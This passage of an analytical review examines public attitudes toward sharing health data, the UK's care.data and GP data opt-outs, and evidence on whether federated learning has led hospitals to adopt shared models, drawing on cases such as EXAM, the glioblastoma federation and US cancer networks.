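Surveys can exaggerate objections too. In Wilke's survey, 44.7% rejected a system that shares data until the patient objects. When insurers began creating the records automatically in 2025, only about 5% of people refused one. The figures measure different things, since a person can dislike the default and still want a record that their own doctor will use. Many people may also not have known they could refuse. Wang, De Viti and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Privacy Guarantees in Voluntary Donation of Private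 Health Data*, treat survey answers as an upper limit on how many people would really share. That seems right when sharing takes effort, but less so when people must make an effort to stop it.

### Who uses the data, and for whose profit

*Health data sharing attitudes towards primary and secondary use of data* (Cascini, Pantovic and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 116 studies with 228,501 participants. Willingness to share data for secondary use ranged from 10% to 98%, and both extremes came from studies of biobanks, which store samples and health information for research. Because the range is so wide, a single percentage is of little use without the question people answered.

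Who receives the data makes a large difference to whether patients object. In *Patient Perceptions on Data Sharing and Applying Artificial Intelligence to Health Care*, Aggarwal, Farag and colleagues (2021) surveyed 408 patients in the waiting areas and wards of a London teaching hospital group in 2018. *Health data sharing in Germany* (2025) also breaks down the German telephone survey by recipient.

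| Who would use the data | London patients willing | German adults willing |
|---|---|---|
| National health service, or health insurers in Germany | 78% | 57% |
| Universities or public research institutions | 66% | 43% |
| Private research institutions | Not asked | 29% |
| Commercial organisations, or small and medium-sized firms in Germany | 26% | 23% |
| Technology companies | 22% | 15% |

Both surveys asked about anonymous data, so worry about being identified does not easily explain the differences. People also distinguish between types of company. In London, 47% were comfortable with drug companies having access and 46% with medical technology companies, but only 7% with insurance companies. Acceptance of health insurers was much higher in Germany, presumably because most Germans belong to a statutory insurer, which is a public body.

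People's general outlook also matters. After accounting for income, education and similar factors, Wilke found that people with no trust in science were more than two points less willing to share data, on a five-point scale, than people with complete trust. Comfort with digital technology also seemed to matter, but its effect disappeared once Wilke added trust to the analysis. This gives some reason to doubt that a better technical design would win people over.

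### What the Nordic and British choice experiment found

In a discrete choice experiment, people make choices about arrangements that differ in several features, and researchers use those choices to estimate how much each feature matters. *Preferences of the Public for Sharing Health Data* (Viberg Johansson, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) reports one conducted in Sweden, Norway, Iceland and the United Kingdom in 2020. Each person accepted or rejected 16 proposals to pass health information to a new user. The researchers told everyone to assume that the information was pseudonymised.

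Their model gives every feature a score, adds the scores for a proposal to get a total $V$, and turns the total into a chance of acceptance:

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-V}}$$

A difference of $d$ between two scores multiplies the odds of acceptance by $e^d$. The scores for all four countries together imply the following effects:

| Change to the proposal | Difference in score | Odds of acceptance multiplied by |
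|---|---|---|
| From not telling people to telling them and letting them opt out | 1.41 | 4.1 |
| From no review to a committee that reviews both the transfer and the use | 0.79 | 2.2 |
| From marketing to checking the quality of a service | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| From a technology company as the new user to a national authority | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| From a technology company as the original collector to the person's own healthcare provider | 0.30 | 1.3 |

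Telling patients and letting them opt out mattered more than who received the data. If a hospital gave records to a technology company for product development without telling patients or having the plan reviewed, 32% would accept it. That rises to 63% if patients know and can opt out, and to 77% if a committee also reviews the use. Across the combinations in the study, acceptance ranged from 14%, for marketing by a technology company without notice or review, to 85%.

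The averages hide sharp disagreements. About 27% of people leaned strongly towards refusing whatever the researchers proposed, while 18% leaned towards accepting. The results may also overstate support for sharing, because the analysis covers only 1,967 of the 5,199 people who started the questionnaire. Most of the others did not finish, and they may have been less interested in sharing or less favourable to it.

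Findings on whether an opt-out is enough differ between countries and studies. Viberg Johansson and colleagues expected people to prefer giving consent, but an opt-out scored very slightly higher. In Germany, over 80% supported active consent. In London, 56% agreed that researchers should be able to use anonymised records without consent, as British law already allowed. The journalist Hagen reports in *Survey* on a 2020 choice experiment with 3,539 US adults. Consent mattered most to them, followed by the ability to have data deleted, regulatory oversight and openness about how organisations use the data.

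None of these studies tested whether patients care where their records are stored, but two contain hints. In London, 84% supported creating a large pooled dataset of anonymised records for AI research at the hospital's partner university. In Germany, 57% thought it important that a state agency store and transfer the data. Many people seem content with a central database if they trust whoever runs it.

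There are also hints on the other side. When Aggarwal and colleagues mentioned a very small chance that someone could re-identify the data after the transfer, support fell to 56%. The eight UK focus groups in *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research* doubted that anonymisation was reliable, especially for rare conditions, and preferred sharing for a specific purpose to large-scale data collection. Federation could ease that worry, although a federation can also be very large and train one model after another.

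### The UK's opt-outs

England has twice tried to copy the records of general practitioners (GPs) into a national database, and both attempts failed after public opposition. In 2013, NHS England announced the first, care.data, which would link GP and hospital records for research and planning. It sent a leaflet to every household in January 2014, but a BBC poll soon afterwards found that fewer than a third of adults remembered getting it. Newspapers then reported that an NHS body had earlier sold hospital data on 47 million patients to a society of actuaries, who used the data to study insurance risks.

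NHS England paused care.data in February 2014, and the government closed it in 2016. By then about 1.2 million people, roughly 2% of the population, had objected to the national data centre passing on their information. The centre had admitted it had not acted on about 700,000 objections, because it had found no way to do so without disrupting those patients' care.

The second programme, General Practice Data for Planning and Research, was meant to let NHS Digital, which then ran national data services, collect pseudonymised records from every practice in England. People got about six weeks' notice in May 2021. About 1.3 million registered a national opt-out in June alone, bringing the total to around 3 million, or 5% of patients. In July the government postponed the programme indefinitely and promised that researchers would have to work in a secure environment, that people who opted out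 later could have their data deleted, and that a proper publicity campaign would come first.

Opt-out totals count real decisions, but they measure opinion imperfectly. *Unlocking the promise of UK health data* describes two focus groups on GP data with 24 people, chosen to include both people who had opted out and people who had not. Several did not know whether they had opted out, and others had tried to but turned out not to have succeeded. The participants were unusually well informed, because the organisers recruited them through a patients' charity. The 5% opt-out figure therefore leaves out people who tried to opt out and failed, or who never heard that they could, and it may include some who would happily share their data with a university.

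Both programmes would have created a large central copy, so an advocate of federation could reasonably cite these opt-outs as evidence. Critics objected to the copy, but also to the short notice, the possible sale of data and the vague list of permitted users. The totals don't show how many people would have stayed in if the copy alone had been dropped.

OpenSAFELY is better evidence for keeping records in place. It is a federated query system, run from the University of Oxford, that lets researchers send code to the data centres where two companies already store most English GP records. Researchers develop the code on made-up data, never see a patient's record, and receive only checked results. GP leaders who had criticised the 2021 programme supported OpenSAFELY, and three citizens' juries that year examined three pandemic data programmes and supported it most strongly. OpenSAFELY also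 began with a narrow purpose, COVID-19, and publishes all the code that researchers run. This openness may have won as much trust as keeping the records in place did.

### The Foresight dispute

In May 2025 researchers at University College London and King's College London announced that they were training Foresight, a generative model that predicts what will happen next in a patient's health, on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England. The training took place in NHS England's secure environment, and neither the records nor the model would leave it. Amazon and the software company Databricks supplied computing but had no access to the data.

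Despite these safeguards, the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners complained that nobody had consulted them. GPs had supplied their patients' records for COVID-19 research, and the two bodies questioned whether the permission to use them covered training a model of this kind. NHS England replied that the pilot was for COVID-19 research, but paused it while looking into the complaint.

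Patients had little say in whether their records were used. NHS England considered the records de-identified, so it did not apply the national opt-out, but the dataset did leave out people who had told their GP practice not to release their data. If someone objected after training, removing their contribution from the model would have required retraining it.

Foresight used pooled records, so it does not test federation. But it came close to offering what federation promises patients, since outsiders received no copy and the model stayed inside the NHS. The dispute was about what the records were used for and whether that use had been permitted. If the researchers had sent the model to each practice's own records, GPs could still have asked whether they had agreed to it. But they could have cut off access themselves, whereas with a central copy they had to ask NHS England to stop.

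### Has anyone tested federation on patients?

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) recommended teaching people what a system sends to the server, and checking that they understood, before asking for their preferences. *Caring Without Sharing* (2022), which proposes using federated learning on data that people collect about their cities, called it an urgent question whether the method would ease users' privacy concerns at all. No published study appears to have described both a federated and a pooled version of the same medical project to patients and compared their answers.

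*Survey on cancer patients' attitudes towards AI and data protection* (2025) comes from FLUTE, an EU project that develops federated learning for prostate cancer. It reports that 76.9% of 117 patients at an Italian cancer centre were willing to share their data for research to improve cancer care. Their understanding of data protection varied. These patients had a strong personal interest in cancer research, and the figure measures their willingness to share data in general. It does not show that federation made anyone more willing.

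For *New ways to use imaging data in cardiovascular research*, the organisers did ask directly about federated learning. They invited people involved in UK heart imaging research, including patient and public representatives, data scientists, NHS staff and dataset custodians. This group can judge whether the method is practical, but it is not a sample of patients.

Researchers can also ask people whether a guarantee would reassure them. In *Patient Perceptions and Acceptance of Blockchain-Based Health Data Sharing in Oncology*, 92 of 110 cancer patients said they would be more willing to share if someone guaranteed anonymity and encryption. This is weak evidence, because hardly anyone would say that extra protection puts them off. A better test would give the guarantee to some people and not to others.

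Wang and colleagues recruited 494 US adults online and asked each to imagine that an organisation wanted their medical record to help develop a treatment. The organisation was a company for half of them and a non-profit for the rest. Most also read about one of four guarantees: removing identities, limiting access to authorised scientists, deleting the data after a set time, or using the data only for the stated treatment. Some of these people also learned that experts, or anyone who wished, could check that the technology worked.

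The guarantees mainly helped the company. Among people who read nothing about privacy, 26% expected a company to keep their name off the data, compared with 68% of those who read that it would remove identities. For non-profit bodies, the figures were 52% and 67%. People who expected more privacy were more willing to donate. But mentioning a guarantee did not significantly raise willingness to donate to a non-profit body, because 89% were willing without one. That 89% is imprecise because the group had only 21 people. Audits made almost no difference to willingness, except when they checked that a company kept to its stated purpose.

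The researchers in this study tested the wording in 17 interviews and excluded people who said they had not understood the scenario. Even so, about a third of those who read that the technology removed identities did not expect it to. Some may have misread the sentence, and others may not have believed it. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang and Dubey (2024) quote a participant who wrote that "corporate data breaches are very common", and others who thought that hackers or curious employees would get access to the data whatever was promised.

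Federation was not one of the four guarantees, but if it works like them, it will reassure people most when a company is in charge and add little when a trusted public hospital is. Wang and colleagues worry about "privacy washing", in which a company advertises a privacy technology mainly to get people to hand over more data. A company could advertise federation in the same way, and its claim that no records leave the hospital would be true.

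### Experiments on where protection happens

Experiments on differential privacy bear more closely on whether people care where their data is held. In the "central" form, an organisation collects everyone's true data and adds noise before publishing anything. In the "local" form, each person's device adds noise first, so the organisation never receives the true data. Federation presents a similar choice, though it differs from both forms, because people have to decide how much they care whether an organisation gets a readable copy of their data.

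*Using Illustrations to Communicate Differential Privacy Trust Models* (2022) used pictures to explain the two forms and a third in which an intermediary shuffles the data. Average willingness to share was 5.06 with local protection and 4.44 with central protection. It was 5.05 when the data served the public good and 4.60 when they served commercial interests. Withholding the readable copy therefore affected willingness slightly more than the purpose did in this experiment, which is the best evidence that design can matter to people. In a second experiment, however, participants rated the privacy of all three forms about equally.

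The effect probably depends on the explanation. *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (2020) reports experiments about a health app, including one with 598 online workers. Participants struggled to distinguish central from local differential privacy when the descriptions gave definitions. They understood better, and were more willing to share data under the local form, when the descriptions spelled out the consequences, such as what someone who broke into the company's database would find. "We use federated learning" is as unhelpful as those definitions because it doesn't give patients a consequence they can judge, such as "A thief who breaks into the research company will not find your record there."

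Two choice experiments varied who would hold the data. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Public preferences for health data sharing governance*, asked 1,481 people in China to choose between pairs of arrangements in which either public hospitals or a neutral agency linked to the government held the data. People preferred the agency for routine records but the hospitals for sensitive data, such as genetic or mental health records. They also cared much more about strong rights when the data were sensitive. Strong rights meant that patients could withdraw, had to confirm every use, and could rely on regular outside audits.

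This finding supports hospital custody where patients have the most to lose, and it is the closest thing to a test of local storage for medical research. But participants were choosing who would hold the data, and a hospital could still send out copies. They also could not reject both options. Most were young and lived in cities, and 91% had a degree. Federation would give such people the custodian they preferred for sensitive data, but not the right to confirm each use.

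The other experiment points the opposite way. *Citizens’ Attitudes to Contact Tracing Apps* asked people in Britain to choose between versions of a COVID-19 app. Some versions sent data to a central NHS server, and others kept most of it on people's phones. Experts generally thought the phone-based design more private, but participants preferred the system run by the NHS, a trusted central body. Some participants had first read that data breaches were becoming more common, but this did not significantly change their preferences. The pandemic may have made people unusually willing to help the NHS.

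### The objection that federation protects only secrecy

Critics argue that federation does not address patients' main objections. It limits who can read a record, but it does not give patients a choice, decide who profits, or prevent a model from harming people like them. Hatherley and colleagues' example of a patient whose records help train an attractiveness score shows the problem with consent, and the London and German surveys show how strongly people feel about profit. If a company owns the finished model, most patients who object to companies profiting from their records still have the same objection.

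Group-level harm is harder to see. Suppose ten hospitals train a model that predicts which patients will miss their appointments. It learns that people from certain poor districts often miss them, perhaps because the buses are unreliable. Clinics use the predictions to double-book those patients' slots, and when two patients turn up, both wait. Nobody has leaked a record or identified anyone in the training data. A patient from one of these districts who opted out of the project is still double-booked, because the model uses her district to predict whether she will attend.

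Jacquemin points to medical systems that gave patients of colour lower priority than white patients. In the best-known case, a US program chose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs. Black patients had cost less than equally ill white patients, partly because they had received less care, so the program underestimated their needs. Researchers estimated in 2019 that fixing this would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from about 18% to 47%. Federated training on the same cost data would have produced much the same program.

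Jacquemin also argues that the label "privacy-enhancing" is itself harmful, because it can make whatever an organisation does with data look legitimate and draws attention away from whether the research question is a good one. This argument has some merit, since a committee told that no data will leave the hospital may approve an appointments model without asking what clinics will do with the predictions.

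Defenders of federation can reply that patients do fear breaches, and that keeping fewer copies of the data makes breaches less likely. *Patient and Public Willingness to Share Personal Health Data* (Baines, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 135 papers covering more than 164,000 people and found that worries about privacy, security and data management were the most common barrier to sharing. In some of the studies, these worries had led patients to withhold medically important information from their own doctors. If federation made patients more open with their doctors, it would be worth having even if it did nothing about profit.

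How much federation reduces the risk of theft depends on which copies of the records remain. If ten hospitals each hold the records of 100,000 patients, and thieves have a 1% chance each year of stealing everything from any given database, thefts from the hospitals' own systems would expose an average of 10,000 patients a year. A pooled database of all million records would add another 10,000. Federation avoids the pooled database and so halves the expected number, ignoring any new weakness in the training software, but a patient who fears a breach at her own hospital still faces the same risk there.

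The objection about group harm is not a reason to prefer pooling either. The custodian of a pooled database could build the same appointments model without asking the hospitals again. Pooling does make it easier to check how a model treats different groups, because an auditor can look at everyone's records together, while in a federation each hospital has to run the check and report its results. But people left out of earlier datasets can be worse off if models never learn from them, and federation may bring in some of their hospitals.

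Federation reduces one harm patients care about, as its defenders say, but its critics are right that patients also need protections it does not supply. Organisers go wrong when they offer that benefit as a substitute for those protections, for instance by telling a patient who dislikes a company's plans that her data will stay in the hospital.

### Should hospitals tell patients, or ask them?

A hospital can train a federated model without telling patients, tell them and let them opt out, or ask each one for consent. The law settles only part of this choice. In Europe, hospitals generally have to inform patients in some way, but a notice deep in a website may satisfy the rule without reaching anyone. Hospitals must also consider what they owe patients, and surveys show fairly clearly that people most dislike not being told that their data are being used. People in the Nordic and British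 experiment wanted notice even though the researchers had told them to assume that the data were pseudonymised. Patients are therefore unlikely to accept federation as a reason for not telling them.

Whether to ask every patient for consent is more disputed. *Responsible AI practice and AI education are central to AI implementation*, a review for medical imaging staff in Europe, recommends federated methods for security and also says that all organisations should seek informed consent before using patients' data to develop AI. Seeking consent is practical in a study that recruits patients in person. *Prospective study validating a multidimensional treatment decision score predicting the 24-month outcome*, a multiple sclerosis study, keeps and analyses each centre's records at that centre, but its patients also agreed to have their data pooled so that the researchers can compare the two methods.

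Active consent is much less practical for a model that learns from old admissions, so US researchers often seek a waiver instead. A model trained only on the patients who agree could also work worse for everyone else. In Wilke's survey, 57% of people in the highest income group were willing to share, compared with 33% in the lowest, so a model that relies on active consent could easily learn mostly from richer patients.

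People also want different amounts of control. In *Patients' and Publics' Preferences for Data-Intensive Health Research Governance*, a survey of about 980 people, 86.5% favoured sharing their data for health research, and 47% thought it highly important to be told about the projects. 35% thought it highly important to decide which projects could use their data, while 23% thought this highly unimportant. Viberg Johansson and colleagues suggest exploring a "thick" opt-out, in which organisations make sure people know about the sharing before treating silence as agreement. They also mention schemes that let each person choose once how often they want to be asked.

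A reasonable rule would be to tell patients whenever their records are used to train a model, and to let them opt out when public bodies are training it for public benefit. Hospitals should ask for consent first when a company will own or sell the model, or when the records are genetic or otherwise especially sensitive, because these are the cases in which support drops most or people want the strongest rights. Where a project singles out a small community, individual consent is not enough, for the reasons Indigenous peoples have given, and the community should also have a say. Federations would lose some data and a good deal of time under this rule, and some national laws already require more.

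The notice itself could be short. It should cover:

- what will leave the hospital, including model updates and any records that outside staff may see
- what the model is for, and who will own it and make money from it
- what could still go wrong, such as a breach at the hospital itself
- how to refuse, and the date after which refusing no longer affects the model.

The date of a patient's refusal matters because the model is trained in rounds. If she refuses after 50 of 200 rounds, the hospital can leave her record out of the other 150, but her record has already influenced the shared model during the first 50. A hospital that offers an opt-out without explaining this limit is promising more than it can do.

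*Models Matter* (2024), which compares ways of explaining central and local differential privacy, warns against testing such notices by counting how many people agree, because the most persuasive explanation is not necessarily the best. Under central differential privacy, the organisation holds the true data, and the police might be able to demand them. The researchers hope a patient worried about the police would understand this and decline. An honest notice about federation should likewise lead some patients to decline, such as those who do not want a company to profit from what it learns from their records.

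## Whether federated designs have led to adoption

Hospitals have joined federations and trained shared models that predict better than their own. There is much less evidence that these models have reached patients, or that the hospitals joined because the design was federated. People often call all of this "adoption", but the word covers five outcomes, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Sites join. Hospitals sign the agreements and connect a computer.
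2. The sites train a model. They complete the training on real records over a real network, instead of on one computer that imitates several hospitals.
3. The shared model beats local ones. It predicts better than a model that each hospital could train on its own records.
4. The model enters care. Doctors use it on patients, with a regulator's approval where the law requires it.
5. Clinicians and patients accept it. Doctors act on what it tells them, and patients are content with care that relies on it.

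A project can achieve some of these without the others. The Nordic-Baltic network, for example, connected hospitals and trained a model on public texts, but its published accounts include no results on detecting medical implants, which it set out to do.

### How many studies use a real network

*Federated learning's uncomfortable truth* cites a 2024 systematic review by Teo and colleagues in which 5.2% of 612 healthcare studies (about 32) involved real-world clinical applications. The review is now more than two years old, and researchers have published several newer counts.

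The most recent review, *Federated learning in cancer imaging* (October 2026), found that 6 of 68 studies (8.8%) trained a model across a real distributed network. Half of the studies split up a dataset artificially and treated the pieces as hospitals, while 47% kept each hospital's records together but still simulated the network. Only 12 studies tested their model on outside data, and 36 used no privacy protection beyond leaving the records in place.

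Two other reviews from 2026 give higher figures. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* reports real-world clinical deployment in 13% of studies. In *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, 9 of 22 studies used real data from several sites. Six of the 22 tested their model on outside patients or at a site they had held back, and none explicitly reported a formal check of whether the model worked equally well across patient groups.

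These percentages don't show that real-world use is growing, because the reviews cover different fields and count different things. A study can train on real records from several hospitals without any doctor using the model.

Paper counts may also understate how practical federated learning is. One researcher can run a simulation in a few weeks on data already on a laptop, while a network of hospitals can take years to produce a single paper. Simulation papers would therefore outnumber papers from real networks even if the networks were spreading quickly. The real projects are better evidence of what hospitals have done than the number of papers is.

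### EXAM and oxygen for COVID-19 patients

In early 2020, emergency doctors had to judge which patients with COVID-19 symptoms would soon need oxygen or a ventilator. *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) describes EXAM, a model that predicts this from a chest X-ray and the patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results. NVIDIA organised the study, and 20 institutions on four continents contributed 16,148 cases. The organisers recruited the institutions between March and May 2020, ran 140 rounds of experiments from August, and published the model at the end of October, much faster than most of the federations described earlier.

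The shared model was clearly better than the local ones at predicting patients' oxygen needs over the next 24 hours. On their own hospitals' patients, the local models had an average AUROC of 0.795, compared with 0.920 for the shared model. On patients from all the sites, the local models averaged 0.667 and the shared model again scored 0.920. Dayan and colleagues report these as improvements of 16% and 38%.

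The larger figure comes from a lopsided comparison. The shared model had trained on patients from every site, while each local model had trained at one site and was tested on patients from all the others. A model trained on pooled data would have had the same advantage, and the study did not include one. EXAM is therefore good evidence that hospitals gain from working together, but it doesn't show whether federation did better or worse than pooling would have.

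The model also did well at three Massachusetts hospitals that took no part in its training. At the largest, it identified 95% of the patients who died or needed a ventilator within 24 hours, and correctly ruled out 88% of the others. A test in another country would have been harder, because these three hospitals and five of the 20 training sites shared an ethics board and were all linked to the Mass General Brigham hospital group.

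Because the records were kept apart, Dayan and colleagues could not see enough of the data at most sites to work out why the model made mistakes. They could look more closely at the largest of the three test hospitals, where one patient the model missed had a record with many values absent and another had moved during the X-ray. They also warn that hospitals often gave oxygen as a precaution early in the pandemic, so the model may have learned what doctors did instead of what patients needed.

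All the participating sites received the finished EXAM model, and NVIDIA put it in its public software catalogue. As of 2021, no regulator had approved it, and Dayan and colleagues recommended using it only for research. They planned to test it on new patients at Mass General Brigham. EXAM had by then achieved the first three outcomes, and they were preparing for the fourth.

### The Federated Tumor Segmentation study

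The 71-site tumour project studied glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer that affects about 3 in 100,000 people. Its model outlines three regions on an MRI scan: the part of the tumour that brightens after an injection of contrast dye, the core that surgeons try to remove, and the whole tumour with the swelling around it. Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) report data from 6,314 patients in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, and call it the largest glioblastoma dataset in the literature.

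Only 55 of the 71 sites took part directly. The other 16 were the sources of an existing public collection of scans. The organisers used 49 of the 55 for training and kept six for testing. After the training sites set aside a fifth of their patients for checking the model, about 4,600 patients' scans were left to train it, which is still a very large number for a rare disease.

Pati and colleagues measured the model by its Dice score, which runs from 0 to 1 and shows how much the model's outline overlaps with an expert's. They compared the model with a starting model trained on 231 public cases.

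| Region | Starting model's score at the participating sites | Improvement at those sites | Improvement at the six test sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright part of the tumour | 0.63 | 27% | 15% |
| Tumour core | 0.62 | 33% | 27% |
| Whole tumour | 0.75 | 16% | 16% |

These gains are over a small public model, not over what the hospitals could have trained for themselves. In a comparison closer to the latter, the four largest sites each trained a model from the same starting point, and the researchers combined the four. The combination did not differ significantly from the federated model on any of the three regions. An interim federated model, trained when only 35 sites had contributed, also did not differ significantly from the final one. Pati and colleagues point out that the interim model already matched the experts' outlines about as closely as experts match one another's, so it had little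 room to improve.

Four big cancer centres might therefore have been enough for accuracy alone. The other hospitals still got a model that most of them could not have built, and gains for patients with unusual tumours may not show up in an average score. But the last few dozen members may add very little to the average result, which matters to a hospital deciding whether to spend months on a federation.

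The organisers had to answer questions from each hospital's security officers, teach staff a common way to mark tumours, and test every connection. Pati and colleagues warn that this amount of work will remain "a huge roadblock" without automated tools. They discovered only after training the model that some tumours at one site with 46 cases had been marked wrongly. The errors seemed to have little effect on the shared model, probably because the site was small.

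The project has led to another federation. In *Federated Learning for Postoperative Segmentation of Treated glioblastoma (FL-PoST)*, RANO, a group of brain cancer specialists, announces a study with Duke University and Indiana University that extends the work to patients who have already had treatment. Researchers have therefore adopted the method again, which is different from surgeons using the model to plan operations.

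### Which hospitals gain from a shared model

*Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) used records of 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals to predict who would die. Compared with the hospitals' own models, federated training raised the average AUROC by about 0.06 for a neural network and 0.05 for a random forest, but by only 0.002 for logistic regression. The large gains were mostly at small hospitals, those with fewer than 500 patients.

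A hospital that would otherwise use logistic regression therefore had almost no reason to federate it. A large hospital had little reason to federate any model, which is consistent with what Kuo and colleagues heard in their interviews.

Some gains from federated training are too small to matter to a patient. In *Privacy-preserving federated prediction of health outcomes using multi-center survey data*, Das, Rafiei and colleagues (2026) predicted how much arthritis patients' pain would change during an exercise programme, on a 100-point scale. Models trained in single Danish regions had a typical error of 18.6 points, compared with 18.2 for both federated and pooled models. The improvement over the regional models was statistically significant, but a physiotherapist would probably not notice it.

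The Danish study was also a simulation. Das and colleagues already had the whole registry and divided it by region to imitate a federation. Studies like this can fairly compare accuracy, and this one suggests that federated training can be as accurate as training on pooled data. They provide no evidence on whether hospitals will join a federation, because no hospital had to decide whether to take part.

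### Networks running in 2025 and 2026

Two American cancer networks indicate how far newer federations have got. Fred Hutch (2026), a cancer centre in Seattle, describes the Cancer AI Alliance, which it co-founded. *Federated Learning*, from the US National Cancer Institute (NCI), describes a network that the institute built and funds.

| | Cancer AI Alliance | NCI network |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Fred Hutch, Dana-Farber, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins | In 2026, Moffitt, Wake Forest, the Medical University of South Carolina and the University of Texas in Houston |
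| Legal terms | De-identified records, with protocols that ethics boards have approved | A member agreement, a transactional agreement and bylaws, which the network has been drafting |
| Work in 2026 | Eight pilot projects | Matching patients to clinical trials |
| Next steps | More models and more centres | A model that predicts breast cancer risk from mammograms and genetic variants |

The alliance has far more money and help than most federations. Memorial Sloan Kettering (MSK) puts the alliance's funding at $40 million and lists seven technology partners, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Dana-Farber says the four centres' records cover more than a million patients. Healthtech Analytics reports that developing the platform together gave the centres a single technical and legal structure. New projects can reuse this structure, which avoids some of the repeated negotiation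 that slowed the European networks.

In one pilot, Fred Hutch is building a model to identify the cancer patients at highest risk of bone fractures. Cancer that spreads often reaches the bones and causes fractures. Early radiation can prevent some of these, but there are too many patients to treat them all. Fred Hutch researchers develop the model on their own patients' data and then send it to the other member centres, which each train it on about 70% of their records and test it on the rest. In March 2026, project leader Clemens Grassberger hoped to have a model running within months, but he remained cautious because he had seen many approaches fail over 15 years.

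Another pilot has already produced a joint result, using an AI tool that turns a researcher's question into code, runs the analysis and explains the answer. In October 2025 the team demonstrated the tool by comparing lung cancer patients' survival on two drugs, using data from all four centres. This is closer to a federated query than to federated learning, because the result did not come from a shared model. The researchers are still checking the tool's answers against their own analyses.

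The NCI's network began with a pilot that included Oregon Health & Science University and the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. In 2025 the institute tested connections with three other centres. It is funding four centres in 2026, including two of those three. The four are adapting MedGemma, a medical AI model from Google, to match patients to trials. Each centre trains a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, and the network combines the adapters, so the centres don't have to exchange the whole model. In March 2026 NCI's *Foundation Models for Cancer Workshop* (2026) was still advertising a talk on the groundwork needed to get such a network running.

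Neither Fred Hutch nor the NCI describes a model from these networks that doctors use in routine care. This is unsurprising for the alliance, which started its pilots only recently. The NCI hopes its network will eventually support itself with revenue. That would be better evidence of adoption than another grant, because someone would be paying for the results.

Germany has some of the largest national networks, including RACOON. In 2021, Hallock and colleagues described another imaging platform at 36 German university hospitals and a British project at 12 NHS trusts. *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology* (2026) describes a network for images of tissue samples that runs on clinical computers behind hospital firewalls. Its developers have published their code so that other groups can set up something similar. Earlier projects had often kept their code private, so each new team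 had to solve the same firewall problems.

### Why federated queries have spread further

The networks with the widest reach mainly run federated queries rather than train shared models. One is Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), an international community of researchers who study health records in a common format called OMOP. Another is the European Health Data and Evidence Network (EHDEN), which uses the same format for its more than 210 data sources in 30 countries.

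The 210 data sources are not directly comparable with EXAM's 20 sites, because a data source can be a hospital, a national registry or an insurer's claims database, and converting its records doesn't commit the owner to joining every later study. The difference in scale is still large, and several things help to explain it.

A federated query is easier for a hospital to handle than federated model training. Researchers write one program, and each site runs it once to produce a short table. Someone at the hospital can read the table and remove any count small enough to identify a patient before sending it. In training, the hospital has to send new model parameters every round, and nobody can check thousands of them by eye.

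Queries can also be postponed, so if a hospital's computer is down on Monday, its staff can run the query on Tuesday. EXAM's training took 200 rounds, and the number of sites taking part varied with their connections and the data they had. If each of 20 hospitals has a 99% chance of being online in any round, at least one will be missing in about 18% of rounds, or about 36 out of 200. The organisers then have to wait or carry on without the missing hospitals.

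The common format also matters because once a hospital has converted its records, it can answer later questions with little extra work. Many federated learning projects, by contrast, prepare data for a single model. The tumour study, for instance, had its own rules for marking scans, which would be of little use to a hospital that next wanted to predict sepsis.

*Federated learning's uncomfortable truth* credits OHDSI and EHDEN's success to years of investment in people, including courses, shared training materials, workshops and conferences. This fits the World Economic Forum's guide to building a federated network, which Hallock and colleagues reported. Only two of the guide's eight steps are technical, and the other six concern trust, incentives, resources and rules.

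A hospital that has already converted its records to OMOP and agreed to answer queries has done much of the work needed for federated learning. It would still need stronger computers to train large models, and a way to protect the model updates it sends. It would also have to prepare images and doctors' notes separately, because OMOP is mainly for structured records.

### Did federation bring the hospitals in?

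A hospital that joins a federated project might also have joined one that pooled data. To find out whether the federated design led it to join, researchers would need evidence of what the hospital would have done without that option.

The most convincing test would be an experiment that invited 100 similar hospitals to the same project, offering a federated version to 50 chosen at random and a pooled version to the rest. If 30 joined the federated version and 20 joined the pooled one, federation would have raised participation from 40% to 60%. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. RACOON could provide something close to it, because its hospitals can use either design. A record of which design they chose for each study, and why, would be useful even without random selection.

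Hospitals that first refused to pool their records and then joined a federation would also be good evidence. The nearest example is EUROmediCAT, a network that studies medicines in pregnancy, but some of its centres stayed out of the central database mainly because of the law rather than reluctance.

The tumour study suggests that some members of federations would have shared records anyway. Several of the hospitals that joined had already contributed scans to the public collection, and Pati and colleagues had to remove those scans so that no patient appeared twice. The organisers also gathered some of the test sites' scans in one place to make later testing easier. These hospitals were willing to release some data, although they may have contributed many more patients' scans to the federation than they would have sent elsewhere.

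Researchers could also use changes in the law to test cause and effect. For example, they could check whether German hospitals joined more federations after the Health Data Use Act of 2024, using hospitals in a country whose law stayed the same as a comparison. No such study appears to exist. The Act can't explain Germany's head start, because the imaging platform was already in place at 36 hospitals by 2021.

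For EXAM, the evidence is the organisers' opinion. Flores, Dayan and colleagues (2021) say in *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients*, an early version of the EXAM paper, that they believe the privacy of federated learning encouraged institutions to take part. They also mention the urgency of the pandemic. That urgency alone could explain much of the participation, because American hospitals were joining N3C, a pooled database of COVID-19 records, at about the same time.

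Sponsorship also makes it hard to tell whether hospitals join because of the federated design. NVIDIA organised EXAM, and technology companies support the Cancer AI Alliance with money and expertise. A hospital might join such a project for the computing power, the publications or the chance to work with famous partners, and might have joined even if the project had pooled its data. Federation has probably brought in some hospitals that could not legally pool their records, but it is unknown how many others it has persuaded.

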